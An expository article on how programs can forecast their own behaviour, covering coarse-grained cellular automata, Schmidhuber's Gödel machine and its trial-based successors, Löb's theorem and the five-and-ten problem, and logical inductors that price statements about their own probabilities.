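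Rule 146 looks random in detail, but it has a coarse version that one can check by hand. A cell becomes 1 only if the three cells above it were 111, 100 or 001. Trying the combinations shows that three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row, so a stretch of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. Let P map each block of three cells to 1 if it is 111 and to 0 otherwise. The coarse rule g is then Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

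A program that runs Rule 146 for a million steps could forecast part of its own output by scanning the starting row once. The final row will contain three adjacent 1s if and only if the starting row contains at least 2,000,003 adjacent 1s.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of some kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and 0–1 reversals. They didn't know whether these 16 have no coarse version or just need larger blocks.

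Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of coarse-graining for Rule 110. The first merges blocks whose differences do not affect the long-run behaviour. With N = 6, it reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols. With N = 12, according to their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, it removes 1,131 of 4,096. The second kind relies on the fact that Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, because each of the three ways to make the middle 0 forces one of the outer 0s to be a 1. If P gives 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for the other 31 blocks of five, the coarse rule is Rule 0, which turns everything into 0 in one step.

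### Are coarse forecasts cheap?

From these results, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that Rule 110 becomes "a much simpler predictable system" when coarse-grained. That is true of the version that ends in Rule 0, but the only forecast it gives is that no block will ever read 01010 after the start. This forecast is the same for every starting row, so it can't distinguish one run from another. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. The version with 63 symbols keeps nearly all the detail, but it still has to be run step by step.

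Coarse-graining alone reduces the computation by only a constant factor. Each step of g covers N steps of f, and each symbol covers N cells, so g needs about 1/N² as many updates, or a ninth for blocks of three. The reduction is large only if g itself has a shortcut, as Rule 128 does.

A second limit is that P determines which question the forecast answers. A forecaster who needs the centre cell of Rule 146 at step 1,000 learns almost nothing from knowing whether long stretches of 1s survive, and in a random starting row nearly all of them vanish within a few steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton that illustrates this limit, though that was not their purpose. Each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Projecting onto the digits gives a correct, non-trivial forecast that takes little computation but contains no information about the letters.

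Sometimes a coarse rule can answer a question that people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a car moves right if the next space is free. If each block is two cells and P counts the cars in it, the coarse rule shows where the jams are and how they move. According to the 2006 paper, the system determines which projections are valid, and the observer can only choose among them.

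Somebody also has to find P. There are $2^{2^N}$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to the blocks of length N, including the two that give every block the same symbol and so don't count. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try them all only up to N = 4. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, fill in the table P one entry at a time and backtrack at the first contradiction. They counted the comparisons needed to search all pairs of elementary rules:

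| Block length N | Possible tables P | Trying every table | Song and Grochow's best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.0 million | 0.73 million |
| 4 | 65,534 | 16.7 billion | 78 million |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | too slow to finish | 5.8 billion |

They searched block lengths up to N = 7 on a laptop and found 56 new coarse versions, all at N = 5 or 6. The new coarse versions of Rule 110 all follow Rule 0 or Rule 255, which turns every cell into 1. The search found none for the 16 rules that had no known coarse version, and nobody has a method for proving that a rule has none at any block length.

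Searching for P, like searching for any shortcut, saves computation only over enough runs, but a valid P works for every starting row and any number of steps.

If we choose a question first and then look for a way to forecast the answer, we may not find one, even when the question is very coarse. The Russian news report *Ученые математически доказали, что знать будущее нельзя даже без случайностей* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment with a two-dimensional automaton whose cells have four states. Every run from a disordered start ended in a still pattern, straight waves or spiral waves, after hundreds to tens of thousands of steps. The researchers simulated a million runs and trained several kinds of model, including neural networks, on 850,000 of them. None of the models did better than chance at predicting from the starting grid whether the final pattern would be still or moving. On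 a 14 × 14 grid, changing one cell changed the type of ending in about half of the cases tested.

The result is experimental and covers only the models that the researchers tried, so the headline is wrong to call it a mathematical proof that the future is unknowable. Simulating the automaton to the end always gives the outcome. Closed loops of cells that wrap around the grid also gave usable signs of the ending during the runs. For still patterns and straight waves, the loops began to disappear somewhat before the end. For spirals, a reliable sign appeared at almost the same time as the spiral itself, too late to be much use as a forecast.

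## Agents that prove theorems about their own code

Seven passes over a row give the same result as a million steps of Rule 90, and we can rely on this shortcut because a short proof shows that it works for every starting row. A program that has its own source code could look for similar proofs about itself, and so deduce something about its own run without carrying out the steps.

A proof can be far shorter than the run it describes, but someone has to find it. As with the five-state machines, finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The simplest method is to check every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so this method would never reach even a two-line proof. Mathematicians and AI systems search far more cleverly, but they can still miss a proof that exists.

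### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite pays. It is a design on paper. The software starts with two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be mediocre. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a stored list of axioms. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

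- what each hardware instruction does to the memory
- what each action costs, and which inputs count as reward
- what the machine may assume about its environment
- what the memory holds at the start, including the software itself
- the goal, written as a formula for utility, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The software can contain a description of itself without circularity, for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

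The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory holds at that moment, such as "at step 7,775,555, cells 6 to 9 hold 1001". Schmidhuber allows such observations partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. A technique can't record memory that changes during the reading, such as the pointer to the current instruction, though it can sometimes deduce the pointer's value from the code.

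A technique can also write a replacement for the machine's software. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a "target theorem", which in outline is

$$u(\text{switch to the new code at time } t) > u(\text{keep the old code and go on searching}),$$

where u is the utility. The machine then waits for time t and hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

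The target theorem is a coarse forecast of the machine's own future, because it ranks two futures without giving the value of either. If a quick rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and the machine will run for years, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, whatever the exact gain. Schmidhuber also imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than going hungry, and leave the details for later.

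### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", as long as the axioms are consistent and a formula can express the goal. Keeping the old code also keeps the proof searcher, so the value of keeping it, on the right-hand side of the target theorem, already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the machine could not prove that it should switch now.

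So "globally optimal" here means better than waiting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new code is the best program for the task, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Consistent axioms are also not enough, because they can still be false, for instance about how the environment reacts, and then the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

The search itself takes an enormous amount of time. The searcher divides its time among the proof techniques, giving longer techniques smaller shares. If a technique consists of 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 options, its share is about one part in 10³⁴, so the searcher needs roughly 10³⁴ times as long as the technique would take alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could later prove that switching to a faster searcher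 is worthwhile, but it has to find that first proof with the original searcher.

A Gödel machine must skip every useful rewrite whose usefulness it can't prove. Sometimes the axioms are too weak, and sometimes a proof exists but is too long for the machine's time or memory. Rice's theorem still leaves room for proofs about particular programs, because it concerns methods that work for all programs. Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans "cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, since people often adopt changes simply because a trial went well.

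### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with trials. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that for most changes to an AI system a proof is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for example, may help one language model and confuse another. Each of their agents is a language model plus Python code that gives it tools and a way of working. The agent edits the Python code but not the model.

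The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. It picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then tries ten programming tasks, and fifty more if it can still edit code. Weak versions stay in the archive as long as they can edit code. This mattered because the line leading to the best agent twice went through a version that scored below its parent.

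After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine had raised its share of tasks solved from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51 percent of the same tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. In a comparison run, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon levelled off. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a full run with newer models, using either its own method or the Darwin Gödel Machine, at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, and attributes most of it to testing.

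Later systems are designed to learn more from each test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit next based on how well each one's descendants have done. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent can also compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its failure on one task with another agent's attempt at it. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave both systems the same starting agent, 200 evaluations and 24 rewrites, on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

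| | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% in 93 hours | 78.3% in 96 hours |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% in 44 hours | 93.2% in 40 hours |

The language model was newer than the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Liu and colleagues also note that expense limited the number of independent runs, which leaves it unclear how much the results would vary.

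Tests alone don't establish what a program does on other inputs. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, compares two rules for whole numbers. One answers yes if the last two binary digits differ, and the other answers yes if the third digit from the right is 1. Both answer no for 3 (011) and yes for 5 (101) and 6 (110), but they disagree about 1 (001). If we know that the correct rule adds up some of the last three digits and answers yes when the sum is odd, then tests on 1, 2 and 4 are enough to determine its answer for every number. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out from arbitrary code which finite set of tests would be enough.

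Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to forecast from the text of an edit whether it would help, which could save a lot of testing. They described each edit with eight numbers and the score of the agent that proposed it, then fitted a formula to 96 edits they had already tested. The forecasts were weak, with a rank correlation with the measured scores between 0.18 and 0.34, where 0 is useless and 1 is a perfect ranking. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 87.0 percent on a set of short Python problems when edits were chosen this way, against 85.1 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method with the same amount of testing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the scores were 86.6 and 86.5. Testing the 96 edits took 6,144 of the 8,496 test runs, so preparing the forecasts took far more testing than the search they guided.

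### Löb's theorem

An agent that does rely on proofs about its own code faces a further limit, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Take a formal system that is strong enough to reason about programs and proofs, and any sentence P. If the system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it also proves P itself. In symbols, with □ for "the system can prove",

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

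The system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system would accept the statement for every P. When P is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to saying that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

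The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as a quine does: "if S has a proof, then P is true".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it also proves "S has a proof". Together with S, this gives P, so P has a proof too.
2. The system can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if S has a proof, then P has a proof".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if P has a proof, then P is true". Joining the two gives "if S has a proof, then P is true", which is S.
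4. So S now has a proof. By step 1, P has one as well.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. The agent and its universe are two programs that contain each other's source code. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a long time for a proof that taking the $5 brings x dollars and taking the $10 brings y dollars, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

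A short search fails and the agent takes the $10, but a long enough search succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 is obviously better. To see why, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof within the agent's limit. The agent finds it, or finds another proof of the same kind first. Either way it takes the $5.
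2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, then P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing but the two programs' source code, which the agent has. Its proof system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

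Because the proof search is limited, the argument strictly requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies when the limit is large enough.

Every step is valid. The agent doesn't take the $10, so any sentence that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true. The agent can also prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 would bring $10. This doesn't contradict P, because the two sentences together imply only that the agent won't take the $10. In this simple case, the correct comparison of $10 with $5 has a very short proof, so an agent that acted on the first comparison it found would probably take the $10. In a harder problem, it might find a misleading comparison first.

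Demski and Garrabrant call P's proof a "spurious proof". An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. Once it is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero. Experience may not help either, because an agent that never takes the $10 never sees what taking it would bring.

### The chicken rule

Decision theorists have a fix called the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Before the agent compares its options, it searches for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

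If the agent's proof system could prove, within the search limit, that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would find the proof and take the $10. Because that run is finite, the system could check it and prove that the agent does take the $10, which would make the system inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, no such proof exists within the limit, and the agent never takes the $10 because of one.

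The rule also removes the spurious proof. The universe's code shows that taking the $10 yields $10, but P implies that it yields $0, so a proof of P can be extended by a few lines into a proof that the agent does not take the $10. As long as the chicken search covers slightly longer proofs than the main search, the main search can't find a proof of P, and the agent takes the $10.

In exchange, the agent loses the ability to predict itself. Like the programs that defy a forecast, it does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. It can't prove what it will choose before it chooses, even though the choice is easy. An outsider who trusts the agent's proof system can work out the result, but the agent can't, because it can't prove that its own system is consistent. The same is true of the machine that searches for a proof that it never stops.

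Critics object that the rule blocks one bad proof but doesn't change how the agent understands consequences. The agent still treats "if I do this, that happens" as a plain logical implication, and a thought experiment called Troll Bridge illustrates the problem. The agent gains by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while its proof system is inconsistent. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

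1. Suppose Q has a proof. The agent then stays where it is, unless the chicken rule or some competing proof sends it across.
2. Either of those can happen only if the system is inconsistent, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if Q has a proof, Q is true, and by Löb's theorem Q has a proof.

The agent never crosses, although its system is consistent and the bridge would have held.

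A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's essay asked whether it would help to use a weaker logic, in which a false sentence doesn't imply everything. Step 3 of the five-and-ten argument would then fail. Another objected that a real agent is never certain of its own source code, or even that it is a computer, and so has a reason to keep looking until it finds that the $10 is worth $10. A third made a similar point, that an AI can't know its hardware perfectly even if it knows its code.

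This reply removes the division by zero, and the derivation above does depend on certainty about the code, but doubt alone doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose an agent is 99.9 percent sure that it will take the $5. It then judges the $10 by the remaining 0.1 percent of cases. If its hardware has failed in most of those cases, it may conclude that taking the $10 is associated with disaster. So an agent with probabilistic beliefs about itself also needs sensible beliefs about actions it almost certainly won't take.

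### Knowing the code or knowing that one is right

How much a machine can know about itself also depends on whether it knows that its knowledge is true. A machine "knows" a sentence, in this branch of logic, if the sentence would turn up sooner or later on an endless list of everything the machine can deduce. A truthful machine lists only true sentences. Suppose that a truthful machine knew its exact source code and also knew that it was truthful. It could then write down a sentence G, "the program with this source code never lists G", where the source code is its own, and reason as follows:

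1. If I list G, then G is true, because I am truthful.
2. But if G is true, I never list it. So I never list G.
3. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.

Once the machine deduces G, it lists G, which makes G false, so the machine is not truthful. William Reinhardt proved a result of this kind, which implies that a truthful machine can have either of two kinds of self-knowledge but not both.

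| What a truthful machine knows about its code | Can it also know that it is truthful? |
|---|---|
| Only that it has some source code | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| Exactly which source code it has | No |

The main result of Samuel Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2018) is that a machine can be in the second position. Alexander defines a family of axiom systems, one for each program n. System n contains arithmetic, basic rules about knowledge, and the axiom that the machine knows exactly what program n lists. By Kleene's recursion theorem, this axiom is true for some n, and the machine that reasons from that system knows its own code. Alexander leaves out one axiom, that the machine knows that whatever it knows is true. The machine is truthful, but without this axiom it can't take step 1 above.

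These machines are idealised, since they can deduce forever. The result doesn't make individual proofs useless. A program that proves "I will stop within a million steps" can check that proof line by line. But it has no general guarantee that everything it proves about itself is right, and Löb's theorem also rules out such a guarantee.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) points out that a truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself but can't know that the copy is truthful. This is a practical problem when a machine builds its own replacement. If a machine working alone builds a different machine, and knows both the new machine's code and that it is truthful, the builder must rank higher than the new machine on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. In the proof, the builder puts the new machine's code into a larger program and reasons about that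 program without running it, so the result holds even if the code would take too long to run.

The values of this measure can't go down forever, so a line of machines in which each builds the next this way has to end. Later machines can still be faster and more useful than earlier ones. Alexander also describes a way around the limit, in which two machines that trust each other write separate parts of a third and keep their parts secret, so neither knows the third machine's full code.

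A Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty if its new code will also act on proofs. To trust the new code in general, the machine would have to prove that whatever the new code proves is true, and if both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules this out. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. It reduces the set of rewrites the machine can approve, though Schmidhuber's theorem remains true. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. A rewrite that changes only the problem solver leaves the same proof searcher on both sides of the target theorem, so the machine may be able to show that the change is an improvement without first proving the searcher reliable.

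## A logical inductor that forecasts its own probabilities

An agent that relies on proofs has no basis for a decision while its search is still running, because the search either finds a proof within its limit or doesn't. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will. A probability would be more useful, because a program could estimate a 70 percent chance of cooperation long before it finds a proof.

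*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. These include statements about what a program will output. Since the procedure is itself a program, it can also assign probabilities to statements about its own output.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. In logic, every statement implies every true mathematical statement, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would then have to be certain about the digit, even without having computed it.

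### Prices and traders

A logical inductor publishes a price for each sentence every day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

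Traders are programs that bet against these prices. The number of steps an efficient trader takes on day n grows at most polynomially with n. Suppose the inductor always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof is found on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10, and from then on it makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day.

A trader "exploits" the prices if it can gain without limit while its possible losses stay limited. To make this exact, let $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ be the cash and shares that change hands on day i, and let W be any way of calling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed by day n. The trader exploits the prices if the values

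$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big)$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit, over all days n and all such W. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

A trader can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of a dollar. Prices that allowed this forever would be exploitable, so in the long run the two prices must add up to $1.

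Any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from must therefore show up in the prices eventually. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run as its input n grows. A trader can buy "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 95 cents, wait until the prover has finished the run, and then do the same for a later n. It gains at least 5 cents each time and never risks more than $1. Since no efficient trader can do this forever, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach $1, however long the run takes. That price is a coarse forecast, based on earlier runs, of the program's output on an input that nobody has yet run it on.

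Given an efficiently generated list of programs that never stop, the inductor's probability that the nth one stops within f(n) steps goes to zero as n grows, for any computable f. This doesn't contradict the undecidability of halting, because the inductor never has to become certain that a program runs forever.

### Prices at which nobody gains

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, but the inductor has to account for those orders when it sets the prices. An inductor that tried to find its own prices by running itself would enter the same regress as Echo.

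Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by making each trader submit a rule that gives its order at every possible price. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make the trader jump from buying to selling. The inductor can then use these rules to look for prices at which the traders gain nothing.

Suppose there is one sentence and one trader, which buys 100 × (0.80 − x) shares at price x but never buys or sells more than one. At 70 cents it buys one share, at 79.5 cents it buys half a share, and at 81 cents it sells one. The order changes gradually from buying to selling, so it must pass through zero, here at 80 cents.

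For many sentences at once, the proof uses a function that raises a price when traders buy and lowers it when they sell:

$$\text{fix}(x) = \max\big(0, \min(1,\; x + T(x))\big),$$

where x is now the list of prices and T(x) the number of shares of each sentence that the traders buy. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders either place no order, buy at $1 or sell at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

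The exact fixed point may not be a list of fractions, so the inductor uses an approximation. It tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the traders would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and in the example above any price between 79.995 and 80.001 cents meets it. The limits for all days add up to no more than $1.

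The search works "whichever sentences turn out to be true", so the inductor can price a sentence about itself without first determining whether it is true. The search needs only the traders' rules and the prices from earlier days, whereas Echo needed the finished output of its own copy. It always ends because a fixed point exists.

Each day, the inductor adds one more trader from an endless list of all efficient traders and merges those added so far into a single trader. It includes copies of each trader with losses capped at $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with a cap of b dollars gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$, so that one trader's losses can't cancel out another's gains. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, but the daily limits keep its total gain to $1 or less.

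### "You will assign this sentence less than 80%"

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will be less than 80 percent sure of this claim. If you are confident then that the claim is true, it is false, and if you are confident that it is false, it is true.

For an inductor, the corresponding sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". A sentence can refer to itself by the same kind of construction as a quine.

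| Price on day n | The sentence is | Who gains on each share |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | false | sellers, 99 cents |
| 81 cents | false | sellers, 81 cents |
| 79 cents | true | buyers, 21 cents |
| 10 cents | true | buyers, 90 cents |

Suppose the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for it to pay out, and then buy another. Each share would bring at least 25 cents of profit, and the trader would never have more than $1 at risk. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the price is 75 cents or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 79 cents, 79.9 cents and so on, and a similar argument, with a trader that sells shares, covers prices above 80 cents.

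The paradox-resistance theorem covers any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1. If $\chi_n$ is a sentence that is provably true exactly when $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < p$, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) = p.$$

On any one day the sentence is either true or false, so someone could profit from a price near 80 cents. To do so reliably, a trader would have to buy at 79.9999 cents and sell at 80.0001, but a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so it can't switch that suddenly. A trader could still profit if the sentence was nearly always false. For example, if the search always stopped at exactly 80 cents, the sentence would be false every day, and a trader that always sold would gain 80 cents a share. The price must therefore fall just below 80 cents on some days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the share of true sentences so far keeps coming back close to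 80 percent.

There was no correct forecast for MacKay's contrary eater because only two forecasts were possible. Allowing probabilities adds forecasts between those two, and one of them, 80%, is almost stable. It matches how often the sentences are true, but it doesn't tell anyone whether today's sentence is true. To find that out, they have to compute the day's price precisely and check which side of 80 cents it is on.

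### Forecasts of its own prices

The paradoxical sentence is an extreme case. For ordinary sentences, an inductor accurately estimates its own prices, as long as it doesn't have to distinguish between prices that are too close together.

The introspection theorem takes an efficiently generated list of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, one for each day, and a lower and an upper bound $a_n$ and $b_n$. It also takes an efficiently generated series of margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero. There are then errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that for every n:

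- If $a_n + \delta_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) < b_n - \delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$.
- If $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is outside the bounds by at least $\delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) < b_n\text{”}) < \varepsilon_n$.

The sentence inside the quotation marks contains the program for computing the price rather than the price itself, so writing the sentence down doesn't require running the program.

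Suppose the bounds are 70 and 90 cents and the margin is 1 cent. Late enough in the sequence, the sentence "today's price is between 70 and 90 cents" costs nearly $1 if the day's price for $\phi_n$ is 75 cents, and almost nothing if it is 65 cents. At 70.5 cents, which is within 1 cent of a bound, the theorem gives no guarantee. The paradoxical sentence always ends up in such a gap, because a price clearly below 80 cents would require the same sentence to cost nearly $1.

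Two further theorems concern averages. $\mathbb{E}_n(X)$ is the inductor's expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1, which it works out from the prices of sentences such as "X is above 0.1" and "X is above 0.2". The sign $\approx_n$ means that the difference between two sides goes to zero as n grows. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\text{”}) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_n(X_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_n(X_n)\text{”}).$$

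In words, the inductor's estimate of its current probability approaches that probability, and its estimate of its current expectation approaches that expectation.

These are forecasts of the present day's prices, which the inductor sets in the same search. For later days, let f(n) be a day after n that is not too hard to compute, such as 2n. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}).$$

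Late enough in the sequence, a logical inductor can forecast its later prices, on average, by reading its present ones. This works because if sentences kept costing 30 cents when their expected later price was 60, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. Reading the present price takes almost no computation, but it doesn't show whether the price will go up or down.

### Trust in later probabilities

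A consistent proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, by Löb's theorem. An inductor can have a weaker kind of trust in itself, which concerns its later probabilities. In rough form,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, an inductor may currently give a sentence a low probability. Conditional on the inductor later giving that sentence a probability above 95 percent, its current probability for the sentence is at least about 95 percent.

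The exact theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)\cdot \text{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)\text{”}\big) \gtrsim_n p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\text{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)\text{”}\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it isn't, and $\gtrsim_n$ means that any shortfall on the left goes to zero as $n$ grows. Ind is 0 up to the threshold $p_n$, rises linearly to 1 over the next $\delta_n$, and then stays at 1.

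The theorem would be false with a sharp switch. Consider the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so its present probability conditional on such a price should be close to zero, and the inductor does make it so. The soft switch avoids this problem by giving almost no weight to later prices barely over the threshold, which is where the prices of paradoxical sentences end up.

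### How long it takes

These theorems use "$\approx_n$", which guarantees that an error eventually becomes and stays small, but they don't give a day by which this happens. The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain early prices either. If the prices of the first billion days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit in that time.

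For this reason the theorems are about lists of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it's hard to say whether an inductor will correctly price a particular sentence about its own price on a particular day, since that depends on whether the prices already reflect the pattern.

They also prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. If such a function existed, we could decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible. We would search for a proof of the sentence. At the same time, we would check its price for each ε on the days after the one the function gives, looking for a price of 1 − ε or less. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough ε. This argument doesn't rule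 out such bounds for narrower classes of sentences.

The computation for a single day is also enormous. With ten sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10³⁰ lists of prices, and the inductor checks each against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. At a billion checks per second, going through all of them would take about 30 million billion years. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They suggest that an inductor would take less time if it only had to withstand faster, simpler traders, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

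*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020) notes that the theory still gave no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. A later Alignment Forum post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, doesn't make the inductor any faster, but it shows that the prices on days $2^{2^n}$ (4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on) withstand even traders whose running time grows exponentially with n. By day 65,536, for example, an ordinary efficient trader already has enough time to imitate the fourth day of an exponential one.

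Another way to save computation would be to concentrate on one statement instead of pricing everything. *Variations of the Garrabrant inductor*, also on the Alignment Forum, suggests starting with traders in that statement and then favouring sentences that affect its price. Its author expects any gain in speed to be difficult to prove, and doesn't know whether the method would work in practice.

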